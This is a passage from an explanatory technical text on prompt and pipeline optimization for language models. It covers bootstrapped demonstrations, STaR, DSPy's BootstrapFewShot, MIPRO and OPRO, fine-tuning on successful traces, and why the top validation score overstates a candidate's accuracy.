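Suppose module 1 writes the good second query in 10 of 100 runs on the film question, and 8 of those runs end in the right answer. In the other 90 runs it repeats the question, and 2 succeed by luck. The filter keeps the 10 successful traces, 8 of which contain the good query, so the good query's share rises from 10% to 80%. A developer can use the queries in these traces as labels, most of them correct, for a step that the dataset doesn't label.

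The filter separates good queries from bad ones only when the query affects whether the run succeeds. On an easier question, repeating the question as the query might find the needed passage 60% of the time. In that case, 54 of the 90 careless runs also succeed, and only 13% of the 62 traces the filter keeps contain the good query. Runs on easy questions also pass the filter more often, so they tend to fill the four places first. Module 1 can then end up with demonstrations of the fault the developer wanted to remove. This danger is realistic, since repeating the question worked more often than not in Bacellar's tests.

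### STaR and Demonstrate-Search-Predict

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had earlier used the same filter to train a single model to reason. Its method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, starts with thousands of questions with answers but only about ten worked solutions. It prompts a model with the worked solutions, has it write out its reasoning for every question, and keeps the reasoning wherever the final answer is right. It then fine-tunes the model (trains its weights further) on the reasoning it kept. The improved model generates the next round's data, and the cycle repeats until accuracy stops rising.

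Zelikman and colleagues show that STaR approximates REINFORCE with a score of 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one. Failed runs therefore add nothing to the gradient, which leaves ordinary training on the successful runs. The match is approximate because STaR uses the model's most probable text instead of sampling, and takes several training steps on the same data.

The zero weight also means the model learns nothing from questions it cannot answer, so progress stops once it solves no new ones. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added rationalization. For each failed question, they gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that leads to it, and removed the hint before training. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions, a model with six billion parameters scored 72.5%, compared with 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone. A fine-tuned GPT-3,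 about 30 times larger, scored 73.0%.

*Demonstrate-Search-Predict* (Khattab, Santhanam and colleagues, 2022) extended the filter from one prompt to a pipeline. One of its training questions is "When was the discoverer of Palomar 4 born?", for which the dataset has only the answer, 1889. A function called `annotate` runs the pipeline on the question without demonstrations. If the run ends in 1889, the function saves its queries and passages as demonstrations. The paper states that this stage "aims to replace the function of backpropagation" by running the program forwards and learning from its errors. However, `annotate` discards the failed runs, so it learns only from the successful ones. DSPy is the successor to this framework.

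### How many runs it takes

At a pass rate of 10%, four successes take $4/0.1 = 40$ runs on average, or 120 language-model calls in the film pipeline. The actual number varies a lot. With 50 training inputs and one attempt at each, the chance of getting fewer than four successes is 25%.

Suppose the optimizer now tries each of the 50 inputs up to five times and collects every success instead of stopping at four. An input fails all five attempts with probability $0.9^5 = 0.59$, so about 41% of the inputs, or 20, yield a trace. This takes about 205 runs.

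The calculation assumes that every input has the same chance of success. If the pipeline always solves 5 of the inputs and never solves the other 45, the pass rate is still 10%, but the optimizer collects only 5 traces however often it tries. Real training sets lie between these two cases, so the estimate of 20 traces is optimistic. DSPy's documentation advises against more than two or three rounds unless the metric is very strict.

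A better teacher raises the yield more reliably. The developer can use a stronger model or a more elaborate program with compatible modules. The developer can also bootstrap twice, using the program from the first round as the teacher for the second.

### Right answers from bad runs

Suppose a pipeline answers yes/no questions. It solves 20% of them and guesses on the rest, and half of its guesses are right. The correct guesses add another 40%, so 60% of the traces pass, but only a third of those are sound. If a prompt uses four passing traces chosen at random as demonstrations, the chance that all four are sound is one in 81.

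In general, if the pipeline solves a fraction $s$ of questions and a bad run passes with probability $g$, the sound fraction of the accepted traces is

$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,g}.$$

With five answer options and random guessing, $g = 0.2$ and 56% of the accepted traces are sound. For a question like the one about Valdoro's birthplace, where a guess might succeed 1% of the time, 96% are sound. An unreliable metric has the same effect as lucky guessing. If a language model grades the answers and accepts one bad answer in ten, a pipeline that solves 10% of its inputs ends up with only 53% of its accepted traces sound.

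Retries make this problem worse, because each attempt is another chance to guess right. If the yes/no pipeline gets five attempts per question, 97% of the questions it cannot solve eventually pass, and the sound fraction falls from 33% to 21%. Zelikman and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried sampling more varied reasoning at higher temperatures as an alternative to rationalization. This consistently produced worse models, and on arithmetic the written working degenerated into nonsense. They say that binary decisions confound STaR, and they leave how to filter out bad reasoning as an open problem.

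A correct answer can hide bad reasoning even when the question is open-ended. In a prompt that DSPy generated for maths problems, one demonstration concerns two shoppers with a 10% discount on $130. Its reasoning includes the false statement "they will pay 10% of $130 = $13", but then subtracts the $13 to get the correct answer, $117. That slip is harmless, but Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, found more serious faults behind correct answers, such as missing steps, misapplied theorems and calculation errors that cancel out. Such cases occurred across all the models, datasets and sampling methods they tested. The problem was worst under pass@N, which, like bootstrapping with retries, counts a question as solved if any of $N$ attempts gives the right answer.

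Automatic checks catch only some of these faults. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, could not detect them well enough, and they had people read the solutions step by step. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) also had experts review 680 solutions, after a language model had drafted a list of ways flawed reasoning can reach a correct answer.

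The metric receives the trace as well as the answer, so the developer can also check the pipeline's intermediate steps. Khattab and colleagues describe a metric that requires the answer to be correct and to appear in a retrieved passage. In the film pipeline, this metric would reject a run in which module 2 guessed "Coimbra" without being given the passage about Valdoro's birth.

Another approach is to judge a trace by what happens when the pipeline reuses it. Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, let agents store their successful runs and retrieve the most relevant parts before each decision. (An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result.) Some of the stored runs had succeeded despite bad decisions, and reusing them led to failures. The paper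 scores each stored run as

$$Q(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i o_i\, f_i(\tau)}{\sum_i f_i(\tau)},$$

where $o_i$ is 1 if the agent succeeded on task $i$ and 0 if it failed, and $f_i(\tau)$ is the number of times it retrieved the run during that task. A run that the agent retrieved four times in a successful task and twice in a failed one gets $4/6 = 0.67$. The score mixes up quality and difficulty, since a mediocre run that is relevant mainly to easy tasks will score well.

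Storing every success raised the agents' success rate from 73% to 89% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world. Methods for removing bad runs and bad collections brought it to 93%. On InterCode-SQL, which requires database queries, storing every success raised the rate less, from 75% to 79%. Five repetitions of the same procedure on that benchmark gave noticeably different results, because the first few successes influence which tasks the agent solves next, which amplifies early chance differences.

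### What the 2023 experiments found

Khattab and colleagues first tested DSPy on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, with 200 questions for training and 300 for development. One program asked the model for the answer directly. Another used chain of thought, which means asking the model to reason step by step before it answers. For the bootstrapped rows below, the optimizer created several sets of demonstrations and kept the one that scored best on the development questions, a search that the next section explains. The figures are percentages of correct answers with GPT-3.5:

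| Program | Demonstrations | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | None | 24.0 | 25.2 |
| Direct answer | Questions and answers from the dataset | 33.1 | not reported |
| Direct answer | Bootstrapped | 44.0 | not reported |
| Direct answer | Bootstrapped twice | 64.7 | 61.7 |
| Chain of thought | None | 50.0 | not reported |
| Chain of thought | Questions and answers from the dataset | 63.0 | not reported |
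| Chain of thought | With human-written reasoning | 78.6 | 72.4 |
| Chain of thought | Bootstrapped | 80.3 | 72.9 |

Bootstrapping raised the chain-of-thought program's score on the development questions from 50.0 to 80.3, slightly above the 78.6 it reached with human-written reasoning. That comparison is biased towards bootstrapping, because the optimizer chose its examples using those same questions, while the human-written examples were drawn at random. On about 1,300 test questions, the two differ by half a point, which chance could easily explain. The result still matters in practice because the bootstrapped reasoning required no human labour. The development gap was larger for Llama2-13b-chat, a smaller open model, which scored 43.3 with bootstrapped reasoning and 34.3 with human-written reasoning, though this comparison has the same bias.

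The direct-answer program improved because its demonstrations unexpectedly led the model to reason before answering, which the program's developers had not asked for. The metric extracts the last number from the answer, so an answer that begins with a calculation can pass. Some of the accepted traces contained such calculations, and using them as demonstrations in effect turned the program into a chain-of-thought program.

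The second test used the program on which the film example is based and questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from two Wikipedia passages. With GPT-3.5, replacing demonstrations taken directly from the dataset with bootstrapped ones raised exact matches from 36.9% to 48.7% on the development questions and from 31.2% to 39.6% on the test questions. Khattab and colleagues also measured how often the searches found both needed passages, which shows whether the query-writing module improved. For GPT-3.5 this rose only from 40.8% to 43.8% on the test questions, so most of its gain probably came from the answering module. For Llama2-13b-chat it rose from 30.8% to 43.5%, so the bootstrapped queries clearly helped that model.

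These scores are now of historical interest. In 2023, OpenAI reported 92% on GSM8K for GPT-4, whose training data included part of the benchmark's training set. Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, measured 72.7% on the same benchmark for Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, without any demonstrations. GPT-3.5 had needed bootstrapped reasoning to reach that score. With bootstrapped demonstrations, Llama-3-8B also scored 46.9% on HotPotQA, above GPT-3.5's 39.6%, though with a slightly different program and set of questions. The models of late 2026 are several generations newer, and grade-school problems no longer distinguish the strong ones.

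DSPy's tutorial now starts with GEPA, an optimizer that rewrites instructions, and mentions BootstrapFewShot as one of the alternatives. Its guide to optimizers still recommends BootstrapFewShot to developers who have only about ten examples.

### Hard tasks, easy inputs and long prompts

Bootstrapping cannot start unless some runs pass. Zelikman and colleagues could not get GPT-2, an early and much smaller model, to bootstrap even on arithmetic. Soylu and colleagues had the same trouble with Llama-2-7B on Iris, a small dataset for classifying flowers by their measurements. The model scored 0.0% without demonstrations, so they had no successful runs to fine-tune on. Bootstrapping demonstrations for the prompt still raised its score to 56.7%, probably because a DSPy teacher starts with labelled examples in its prompt, which can be enough to produce the first correct runs.

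Hints help when the model can work backwards from the answer. On CommonsenseQA, rationalization raised STaR's accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, with the same six-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%. Reasoning produced with a hint covered only 0.5% of the GSM8K training questions, so the model could seldom derive the answer even after seeing it.

On tasks of mixed difficulty, the traces come mostly from the easy inputs. Suppose half the inputs pass 18% of the time and the other half 2%. The overall pass rate is 10%, but nine in ten successes come from the easier half, and a prompt with four demonstrations has a 66% chance of containing no hard example. Repeated bootstrapping can gradually extend success to harder inputs. In STaR's arithmetic experiments without hints, the model generally learned to add numbers of a given length only after it could add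 numbers one digit shorter.

Demonstrations also lengthen the input to every later call. Suppose each search returns three passages of 100 tokens each. Module 2 then reads 600 tokens of passages plus perhaps 100 tokens of question and reasoning. Four demonstrations of the same size add 2,800 tokens, which makes its input five times as long.

Two DSPy variants change what goes into the prompt. KNNFewShot bootstraps from the training examples most similar to each new input, so the demonstrations fit better, but it requires extra runs before answering each input. InferRules has a language model read the demonstrations and write general rules, which it adds to the instruction. A developer can read and correct these rules before using them.

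### Why demonstrations help

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether models need correct labels in their demonstrations by replacing the labels with random ones. A prompt for classifying the sentiment of reviews might show a glowing review with the label "negative". They ran 12 models on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, normally with 16 demonstrations per prompt. Accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all the models, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Random labels still worked much better than no demonstrations.

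Other changes lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with random sentences from elsewhere, most models lost 3 to 16 points. When they replaced the labels with random English words, models that predicted the label directly lost 5 to 16 points. Demonstrations therefore seem to work largely by showing the model what inputs look like, which outputs are possible and what format to use. Using more than eight demonstrations improved results little.

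However, one model, GPT-J, lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong. The experiments also covered only tasks with a short list of possible answers. A search query has no such list, and a bad query in a demonstration is itself an example of how to write queries, so the results are weak evidence that a pipeline can tolerate flawed traces. Sarukkai and colleagues found that bad decisions carry over into later tasks, which suggests that correctness matters more in pipelines.

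If demonstrations mainly convey format, a model that already knows the format should gain little from them. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) supports this for mathematics. On GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark, recent models did consistently well without demonstrations. Examples written by stronger models generally worked better than traditional ones, and sometimes better than none, but overall they brought little or no improvement.

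Demonstrations can convey more in a pipeline. In Soylu and colleagues' tests, bootstrapped demonstrations raised the scores of three open models by an average of 4.4 points on GSM8K and 17.3 points on HotPotQA. The HotPotQA program has to write queries for a particular search engine, and a model has no advance information about which queries work well with it. But part of the gain may come simply from shorter answers. Exact match gives no credit for "Valdoro was born in Coimbra" when the label is "Coimbra", and a few short answers in the prompt are enough to correct that.

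### Training weights on the same traces

The accepted traces can also be used to fine-tune the models' weights. This requires a model that can be fine-tuned, but the finished pipeline no longer needs demonstrations in its prompts. DSPy's optimizer for this is BootstrapFinetune. As Soylu and colleagues describe it, BootstrapFinetune runs the pipeline on all the training inputs, keeps the traces with correct final answers and splits them by module. It replaces the long optimized prompt in each example with the plain one, so that the model learns to produce the same output without the demonstrations. It then pools the examples from all the modules and fine-tunes one model on them. DSPy's current code still pools them by default, but can train a separate model for each module.

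Khattab and colleagues used an early version to move a pipeline to a much smaller model. The teacher combined two bootstrapped HotPotQA programs running on Llama2-13b-chat. It used 200 labelled and 800 unlabelled questions to produce training data for T5-Large, a model with 770 million weights. The resulting program scored 39.3% on the development questions, compared with 42.0% for the best single bootstrapped program on Llama2-13b-chat, which has about 17 times as many weights.

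A more recent example in DSPy's documentation resembles rationalization. GPT-4o-mini sorts bank customers' questions into categories, and during training it receives the correct category as a hint. In an informal run, its score rose from 66% to 87%. The hint ensures plenty of passing traces, but it also makes a pass weak evidence of sound reasoning.

Soylu and colleagues compared training on prompts, weights or both in a method called BetterTogether. It bootstraps demonstrations, fine-tunes the model on traces from the improved program, and then bootstraps new demonstrations for the fine-tuned model. Optimizing the prompts first supplies more successful runs to train on, as it did for GRPO, and the second round of demonstrations suits the changed model. These are the test scores on HotPotQA, averaged over three repetitions:

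| What changes | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.2 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Prompts | 33.8 | 33.3 | 46.9 |
| Weights | 22.9 | 12.2 | 34.8 |
| Prompts, then weights | 36.3 | 32.7 | 42.8 |
| Prompts, weights, prompts | 37.6 | 34.8 | 46.7 |

Bootstrapped prompts account for most of the improvement. Fine-tuning on the unoptimized program's few successes helped little, and it slightly lowered the score for Llama-2-7B. The full sequence beat prompts alone by 3.8 points for Mistral-7B and 1.5 for Llama-2-7B, but made no real difference for Llama-3-8B. Across three tasks and three models, some combination of prompt optimization and fine-tuning scored highest in seven of nine cases. No single combination was consistently best, so a developer would have to try several to get the best result.

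Repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own output can also make it much worse. One round raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 72.7% to 75.1%, but a second cut it to 44.1%. The damage may extend beyond accuracy. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as its main baseline, notes that STaR often harms calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

DSPy's current version of BetterTogether guards against a collapse in accuracy by scoring the program on held-out examples after every step and returning the best version. By default, it holds out a tenth of the training set. Developers can also replace either half of the method, for instance by using GEPA for the prompts and keeping BootstrapFinetune for the weights.

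## Searching over combinations of instructions and demonstrations

Bootstrapping gives a developer usable demonstrations, and a language model can write any number of instructions. The developer must then choose which of them to put in each prompt. Suppose each of the two modules in the film pipeline has ten candidate instructions and ten candidate demonstration sets. Each module then has 100 possible prompts, and the pipeline has 100 × 100 = 10,000 configurations. Scoring all of them on 100 validation examples each would take a million rollouts, or three million language-model calls.

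Real searches can involve many more configurations. For a HotPotQA program with the same structure, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues gave each module 30 instructions and 30 demonstration sets, which makes 810,000 configurations. Their budget allowed about 300 trials, or about one for every 2,700 configurations.

All the methods in this section generate candidates, score some of them with the metric and keep the best. They differ in where the candidates come from and how they choose which ones to score next.

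### Instructions written from examples

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) applies this pattern to a single prompt. Its method, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), gives a language model a few input-output pairs and prompts it for an instruction that would produce those outputs from those inputs. Given "cat, cats" and "box, boxes", the model might propose "Write the plural of the word". APE samples 50 such proposals by default. To reduce the number of model calls, it can score them all on a small part of the training data, drop the weak ones, test the rest on new examples, and use the full training set only for the last few.

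On 24 short language tasks, the selected instructions had an average score of 0.810, compared with 0.749 for instructions written by people, with the highest and lowest quarters of the results left out of both averages. The score rose with diminishing gains as Zhou and colleagues increased the number of proposals from 4 to 128. They also tried further rounds in which the model reworded the best instructions so far. This improved the pool as a whole, but the top instruction tended to stay the same, so APE skips these rounds by default.

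APE's best-known prompt is "Let's work this out in a step by step way to be sure we ..." With InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, it scored 43.0% on GSM8K, against 40.7% for the standard "Let's think step by step." When Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested both prompts on Google's PaLM 2-L in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, the standard prompt did better, scoring 71.8% against 58.8% for APE's.

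### Instructions written from a history of scores

In OPRO, a method by Yang and colleagues, the optimizer model also sees how earlier instructions performed. Its prompt contains the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, sorted from worst to best, and three training examples. The model writes eight new instructions, OPRO scores them, and the best go into the next prompt. A run has 200 of these steps by default. On GSM8K, with about 260 training questions, a run can require as many as 420,000 calls to the target model.

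One run started from the instruction "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5% on the training questions. By step 6, it had produced "Let's do the math!", which scored 78.2%. A later instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", scored 80.2% on the test questions.

The history was essential in this experiment. When Yang and colleagues had the model write 50 instructions at once, none beat the starting one, which scored 60.8% on the test questions. OPRO reached 76.3% by its fifth step, after at most 40 instructions. Zhou and colleagues had found little benefit in further rounds, but they only asked the model to reword a good instruction, while OPRO's prompt lets the model compare many instructions and their scores. The tasks also differed, so the two results don't really conflict.

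On PaLM 2-L, the instruction "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%. An instruction that combined the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", scored 49.4%. No one could have predicted these scores by reading the instructions, so every method here has to run rollouts.

A pipeline gets one score for all its modules' instructions together. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues extended OPRO by giving each module its own history, which lists the module's past instructions with the whole pipeline's score for each. If module 1's instruction improves in the same round that module 2's gets worse, both histories record the same mediocre score. They also tried showing the optimizer model all the modules' instructions at once, which didn't appear to help. Changing one module at a time was no more effective and much slower.

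### Random search over demonstration sets

DSPy's BootstrapFewShotWithRandomSearch is a simpler search over demonstrations. It repeats bootstrapping on shuffled training data, so that each repetition collects different successful traces. It then scores every resulting program on the whole validation set and returns the best one. By default it scores 16 candidates from shuffled data and three others: the original program, one with labelled examples only, and one bootstrapped from the data in its original order. With 150 validation examples, scoring the 19 candidates takes 2,850 rollouts, in addition to those used for bootstrapping.

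Random search generates every candidate in the same way, without using the scores of earlier ones. It still works well because its chance of finding a good candidate doesn't depend on the size of the space. If a method draws $N$ candidates at random, the chance that at least one belongs to the best fraction $q$ of all candidates is $1-(1-q)^N$. With 16 draws, that is 81% for the best tenth but only 15% for the best hundredth, so a small search usually finds a good candidate but seldom an exceptional one. Both figures assume that the scores identify the best candidate without error.

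A developer can also keep several of the programs and combine their answers by vote. Khattab and colleagues did this with their bootstrapped chain-of-thought programs for GSM8K, and GPT-3.5's test score rose from 72.9% to 81.6%. This takes more computation because every question runs through every program.

### MIPRO

MIPRO, which Opsahl-Ong and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches over instructions and demonstrations together. The current version in DSPy, MIPROv2, first bootstraps several demonstration sets, as random search does. An optimizer model then writes several instructions for each module, and a statistical search looks for a good combination of instructions and demonstration sets.

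APE needs input-output pairs to write instructions, and the developer has none for module 1 of the film pipeline. MIPRO gets them from the bootstrapped traces. According to DSPy's documentation, the optimizer model also receives a summary of the training data, a summary of the pipeline's code and of the module in question, and a randomly chosen tip such as "be creative" or "be concise". Opsahl-Ong and colleagues call this grounding. The film pipeline's code shows that module 1 runs twice, and the traces show that its second query usually contains a name. The optimizer model could use this to suggest an instruction such as "If a passage names the person, search for that name."

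A language model writes the data summary. In the 2024 version, the model reads the training set in batches and adds to a list of observations until it has replied five times that it has nothing to add. It then condenses the list into two or three sentences.

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested grounding by running their version of OPRO with and without it. Grounding raised the test score from 25.7 to 32.5 on HoVer, where the program must find the documents needed to check a claim, and from 36.0 to 39.0 on HotPotQA. It lowered the score from 76.1 to 73.5 on ScoNe, a set of logic puzzles about negation.

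Grounding can also make the optimizer model copy details from the examples it reads. One instruction for HotPotQA's query module was to find the director of a particular film connected with Steven Spielberg, whatever the question. The program with this instruction scored 34.6 on the training data, slightly below the original program's 35.4. But an equally odd instruction, which described a detective and a suspect wearing gloves, was the best in a ScoNe run and raised the training score from 57.0 to 65.4. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues suggest that such instructions may, in effect, serve as demonstrations.

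### How the surrogate assigns credit

To choose among the combinations, MIPRO uses a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that estimates from past trials which configurations are likely to score well. Its surrogate is a tree-structured Parzen estimator. After some initial trials, the estimator divides the configurations tried so far into a good group, the top fraction $\gamma$ by score, and the rest. Let $\ell(c)$ be the estimated probability of configuration $c$ within the good group and $g(c)$ its probability within the rest. By Bayes' rule,

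$$P(\text{good} \mid c) = \frac{\gamma\,\ell(c)}{\gamma\,\ell(c) + (1-\gamma)\,g(c)},$$

which increases with the ratio $\ell(c)/g(c)$. The estimator draws several configurations from $\ell$, and MIPRO runs the one with the highest ratio.

Suppose the film pipeline has had 20 trials, the best five form the good group, and each module has two candidate instructions. In this example, the estimator adds one to every count so that no probability is zero. An instruction that appears in four of the five good trials therefore gets $\ell = (4+1)/(5+2) = 0.71$.

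| Instruction | Good trials (of 5) | Other trials (of 15) | $\ell$ | $g$ | $\ell/g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1: "If a passage names the person, search for that name" | 4 | 3 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 3.0 |
| Module 1: the original | 1 | 12 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.4 |
| Module 2: "Read the passages and answer the question" | 3 | 9 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 1.0 |
| Module 2: the original | 2 | 6 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 1.0 |

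With $\gamma = 0.25$, a trial has a 50% chance of being good if it uses module 1's new instruction and an 11% chance if it uses the original. Module 2's instruction makes almost no difference. The estimator detects the effect of module 1's instruction just by counting which choices appear in the high-scoring trials, without examining any queries or passages.

The table treats each choice separately, which fails when choices depend on each other. Suppose instruction A works only with demonstration set 1, and instruction B only with set 2. All four options appear equally often among the good trials, so every ratio is 1. MIPRO therefore uses a multivariate version of the estimator, which models whole combinations and can learn that A works with set 1. The multivariate version needs more trials because each pair appears less often than each option.

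Counting has other limits. If module 1's new instruction appeared mostly with a good demonstration set, the estimator could not separate their effects until later trials used them apart. It also chooses only from a fixed set of candidates. If none of them tells module 1 to search for the director's name, counting will not produce one that does, even though a person could see the need for it in one failed trace.

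Showing failures to a language model may not be enough to overcome this. Yang and colleagues replaced the random examples in OPRO's prompt with questions that the target model had answered wrongly. They got similar results and concluded that the optimizer model could not tell from the errors alone what had caused them.

In a variant called MIPRO++, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues instead used the surrogate to tune how the optimizer model writes instructions. The surrogate learns, for example, whether to include the data summary and which tip to give. This raised the test score for instruction-only optimization on ScoNe from 71.5 to 75.7, but made no real difference on HoVer.

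### Small batches and full evaluations

MIPRO scores most trials on a small random batch, 35 examples by default in DSPy, because running each configuration on the whole validation set would use up the budget quickly. With 35 examples, the score of a program that is right half the time has a standard error of 8.5 percentage points, so a single score is weak evidence about a configuration. But each instruction appears in many trials, and the surrogate pools their scores. In the table above, module 1's new instruction appeared in seven trials, or 245 rollouts.

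After every five batch trials, MIPROv2 runs the configuration with the best average on the full validation set. At the end, it returns the program that scored highest on the full set. With 200 validation examples, 40 batch trials take 1,400 rollouts and eight full evaluations take 1,600, for a total of 3,000. Running all 40 trials on the full set would take 8,000.

DSPy's guide recommends MIPROv2 for runs of 40 trials or more with at least 200 examples, and random search for developers with about 50 examples. According to the guide, a typical simple optimization costs around $2 and takes around ten minutes. In one informal run, MIPROv2's cheapest setting raised a HotPotQA agent's score from 24% to 51%.

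### Seven programs in 2024

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues compared the methods on seven programs, with Llama-3-8B as the target model and mostly GPT-3.5 as the optimizer model. They ran each method five times, and the table gives average test scores. The two middle columns show the best of several optimizers, which gives them a slight advantage over MIPRO.

| Program | Unoptimized | Best with instructions only | Best with demonstrations only | MIPRO (both) |
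|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoNe | 69.1 | 76.1 | 77.4 | 79.4 |
| HotPotQA | 36.1 | 39.3 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| HoVer | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.6 | 39.0 |
| HotPotQA Conditional | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| Iris | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
| Iris with a misspelled prompt | 32.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
| Heart Disease | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

MIPRO had the highest average score on five of the seven tasks, although its lead on HotPotQA was not statistically significant. The paper's headline gain of 13 points matches the gap on HotPotQA Conditional, where MIPRO scored 23.3 and random search over demonstrations scored 10.4. On the same task, MIPRO beat the best instructions by 8.7 points.

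HotPotQA Conditional is an artificial task that Opsahl-Ong and colleagues designed to need instructions. The answer must be in lowercase if it is a person, have no punctuation if it is a place, end with "Peace!" if it is a date, and otherwise be in capitals. A few demonstrations may not cover all four rules, and even if they do, the model has to guess the rules from them. The starting instruction stated the rules, which mattered because the optimizers, as the paper notes, had little ability to infer such rules.

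On most of the other programs, demonstrations alone did better than instructions alone. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that different demonstration sets led to very different scores, and inferred that good ones convey a way of reasoning as well as a format. But format probably accounts for much of the gain on Heart Disease. The answer there is yes or no, and a score of 26.8 is well below what guessing would score, so many answers were probably in a form the metric didn't accept.

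These results are for a small model from 2024. Since then, GEPA, which rewrites only instructions, has scored higher than MIPROv2 in tests reported in GEPA's own paper.

### Demonstrations against instructions

Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, limiting every method to 32 evaluations on the validation set. They used more than 20 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, and put three bootstrapped demonstrations in each prompt. The table gives average test accuracy for PaLM 2. ProTeGi, the best instruction optimizer on these tasks, has a language model criticize errors and rewrite the instruction. "Mutation" means repeatedly swapping one demonstration in the best set found so far.

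| Instruction | No demonstrations | Chosen at random | Random search | Mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 60.3 | 66.9 | 71.2 | 72.9 |
| Optimized by ProTeGi | 68.1 | 70.8 | 75.9 | 77.3 |

Optimizing demonstrations by mutation with the 32 evaluations gave 72.9%. Using them to optimize the instruction gave 68.1%, or 70.8% with random demonstrations added. Optimizing both gave 77.3% but took 64 evaluations. In another test, with APE as the instruction optimizer, Wan and colleagues divided 32 evaluations between the two. Every division they tried beat using all 32 on one, and the best came close to the result with 64.

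With Gemini 1.5 Flash, a newer model, ProTeGi's instruction added 5.3 points without demonstrations but only 1.2 when the prompt already included demonstrations chosen by random search. With the original instruction, using three well-chosen correct answers from the model as demonstrations scored 83.3%, more than the 80.4% from using all of its correct answers.

The winning sets of demonstrations gave the model a pattern to copy. In one task, dancers keep swapping partners and the model has to say who ends up with whom. A demonstration that tracked each swap helped raise accuracy from 38% to 86%. On a sarcasm recognition task, where step-by-step reasoning is known not to help, the best demonstrations gave only the answer, and the model did the same even when instructed to reason step by step.

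Some of the success of optimized instructions also comes from examples. Wan and colleagues found that a prompt ProTeGi wrote for an adjective-ordering task contained validation questions copied into the instruction, along with the model's wrong answers. The full prompt scored 84.5%, the copied examples alone 80.5%, and the rest of the instruction 71.0%. A comparison that labels such a prompt "instructions only" therefore understates how much demonstrations contribute.

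Both papers suggest that, with the models of that time, it was better to optimize demonstrations before instructions, unless the task had rules that examples could not show. But Wan and colleagues tested single prompts, so their evidence applies only indirectly to pipelines.

### Why the winning score is too high

Every method in this section picks the candidate with the highest measured score, and that score is partly luck. Suppose an optimizer tests 20 candidates that are all truly 60% accurate, each on 50 examples. The standard error of each score is

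$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{50}} = 0.069.$$

The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best score will therefore be about $0.60 + 1.87 \times 0.069 = 0.73$, so the optimizer will report a gain of 13 points even though there was no real improvement.

In general, for $K$ equally good candidates with accuracy $p$ and $n$ validation examples, the expected best score is roughly

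$$p + c_K\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $c_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ standard normal draws: 1.54 for 10 candidates, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. With 20 candidates, 200 examples would bring the best score down from 73% to 66%, and 500 examples to 64%. With 50 examples, raising the number of candidates to 100 would push it up to 77%.

A separate test set shows the inflation but does not correct a bad choice. Suppose one of the 20 candidates has a true score of 65% and the others have true scores of 60%. The better candidate gets the top measured score about 16% of the time with 50 examples and about 65% of the time with 500.

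The formula assumes that the candidates' errors are independent. In practice, the candidates all answer the same questions, some of which are easy or hard for every candidate, so the best score overstates accuracy by less than the formula predicts. If all 20 candidates get 20 of the 50 questions right and 10 wrong, and have an even chance on the remaining 20, their accuracy is still 60%, but the best score falls from 73% to 68%. Small random batches lose this advantage because each candidate answers different questions. Among 300 candidates with 60% accuracy, each scored on its own batch of 35, the highest score would be about 83%.

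MIPRO's full evaluations reduce this error because a configuration that scores well on a lucky batch must still be tested on more examples. Some error remains because the optimizer picks the highest of several full scores. On Iris, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found that MIPRO's programs averaged 98.4% on the 75 training flowers used for selection and 88.6% on the test flowers. With more data, a developer can reduce the error further by using a larger validation set or by reserving some examples only for choosing among the last few candidates. A developer with only 50 examples is better off testing fewer candidates and keeping the original prompt unless the winner's lead is larger than luck would explain.

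## Written feedback from a language model in place of a gradient

When module 2 answers "Leeds", the metric returns 0, which shows only that the run failed. A score carries one bit of information if the pipeline is right half the time, and about half a bit on average if it is right 90% of the time. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) points out that signals this small leave out why one output is better than another and how to improve it. The failed trace contains that information, because passage A names Ines Valdoro and the second query doesn't use the name. A person who read the trace could correct module 1's instruction in a minute.

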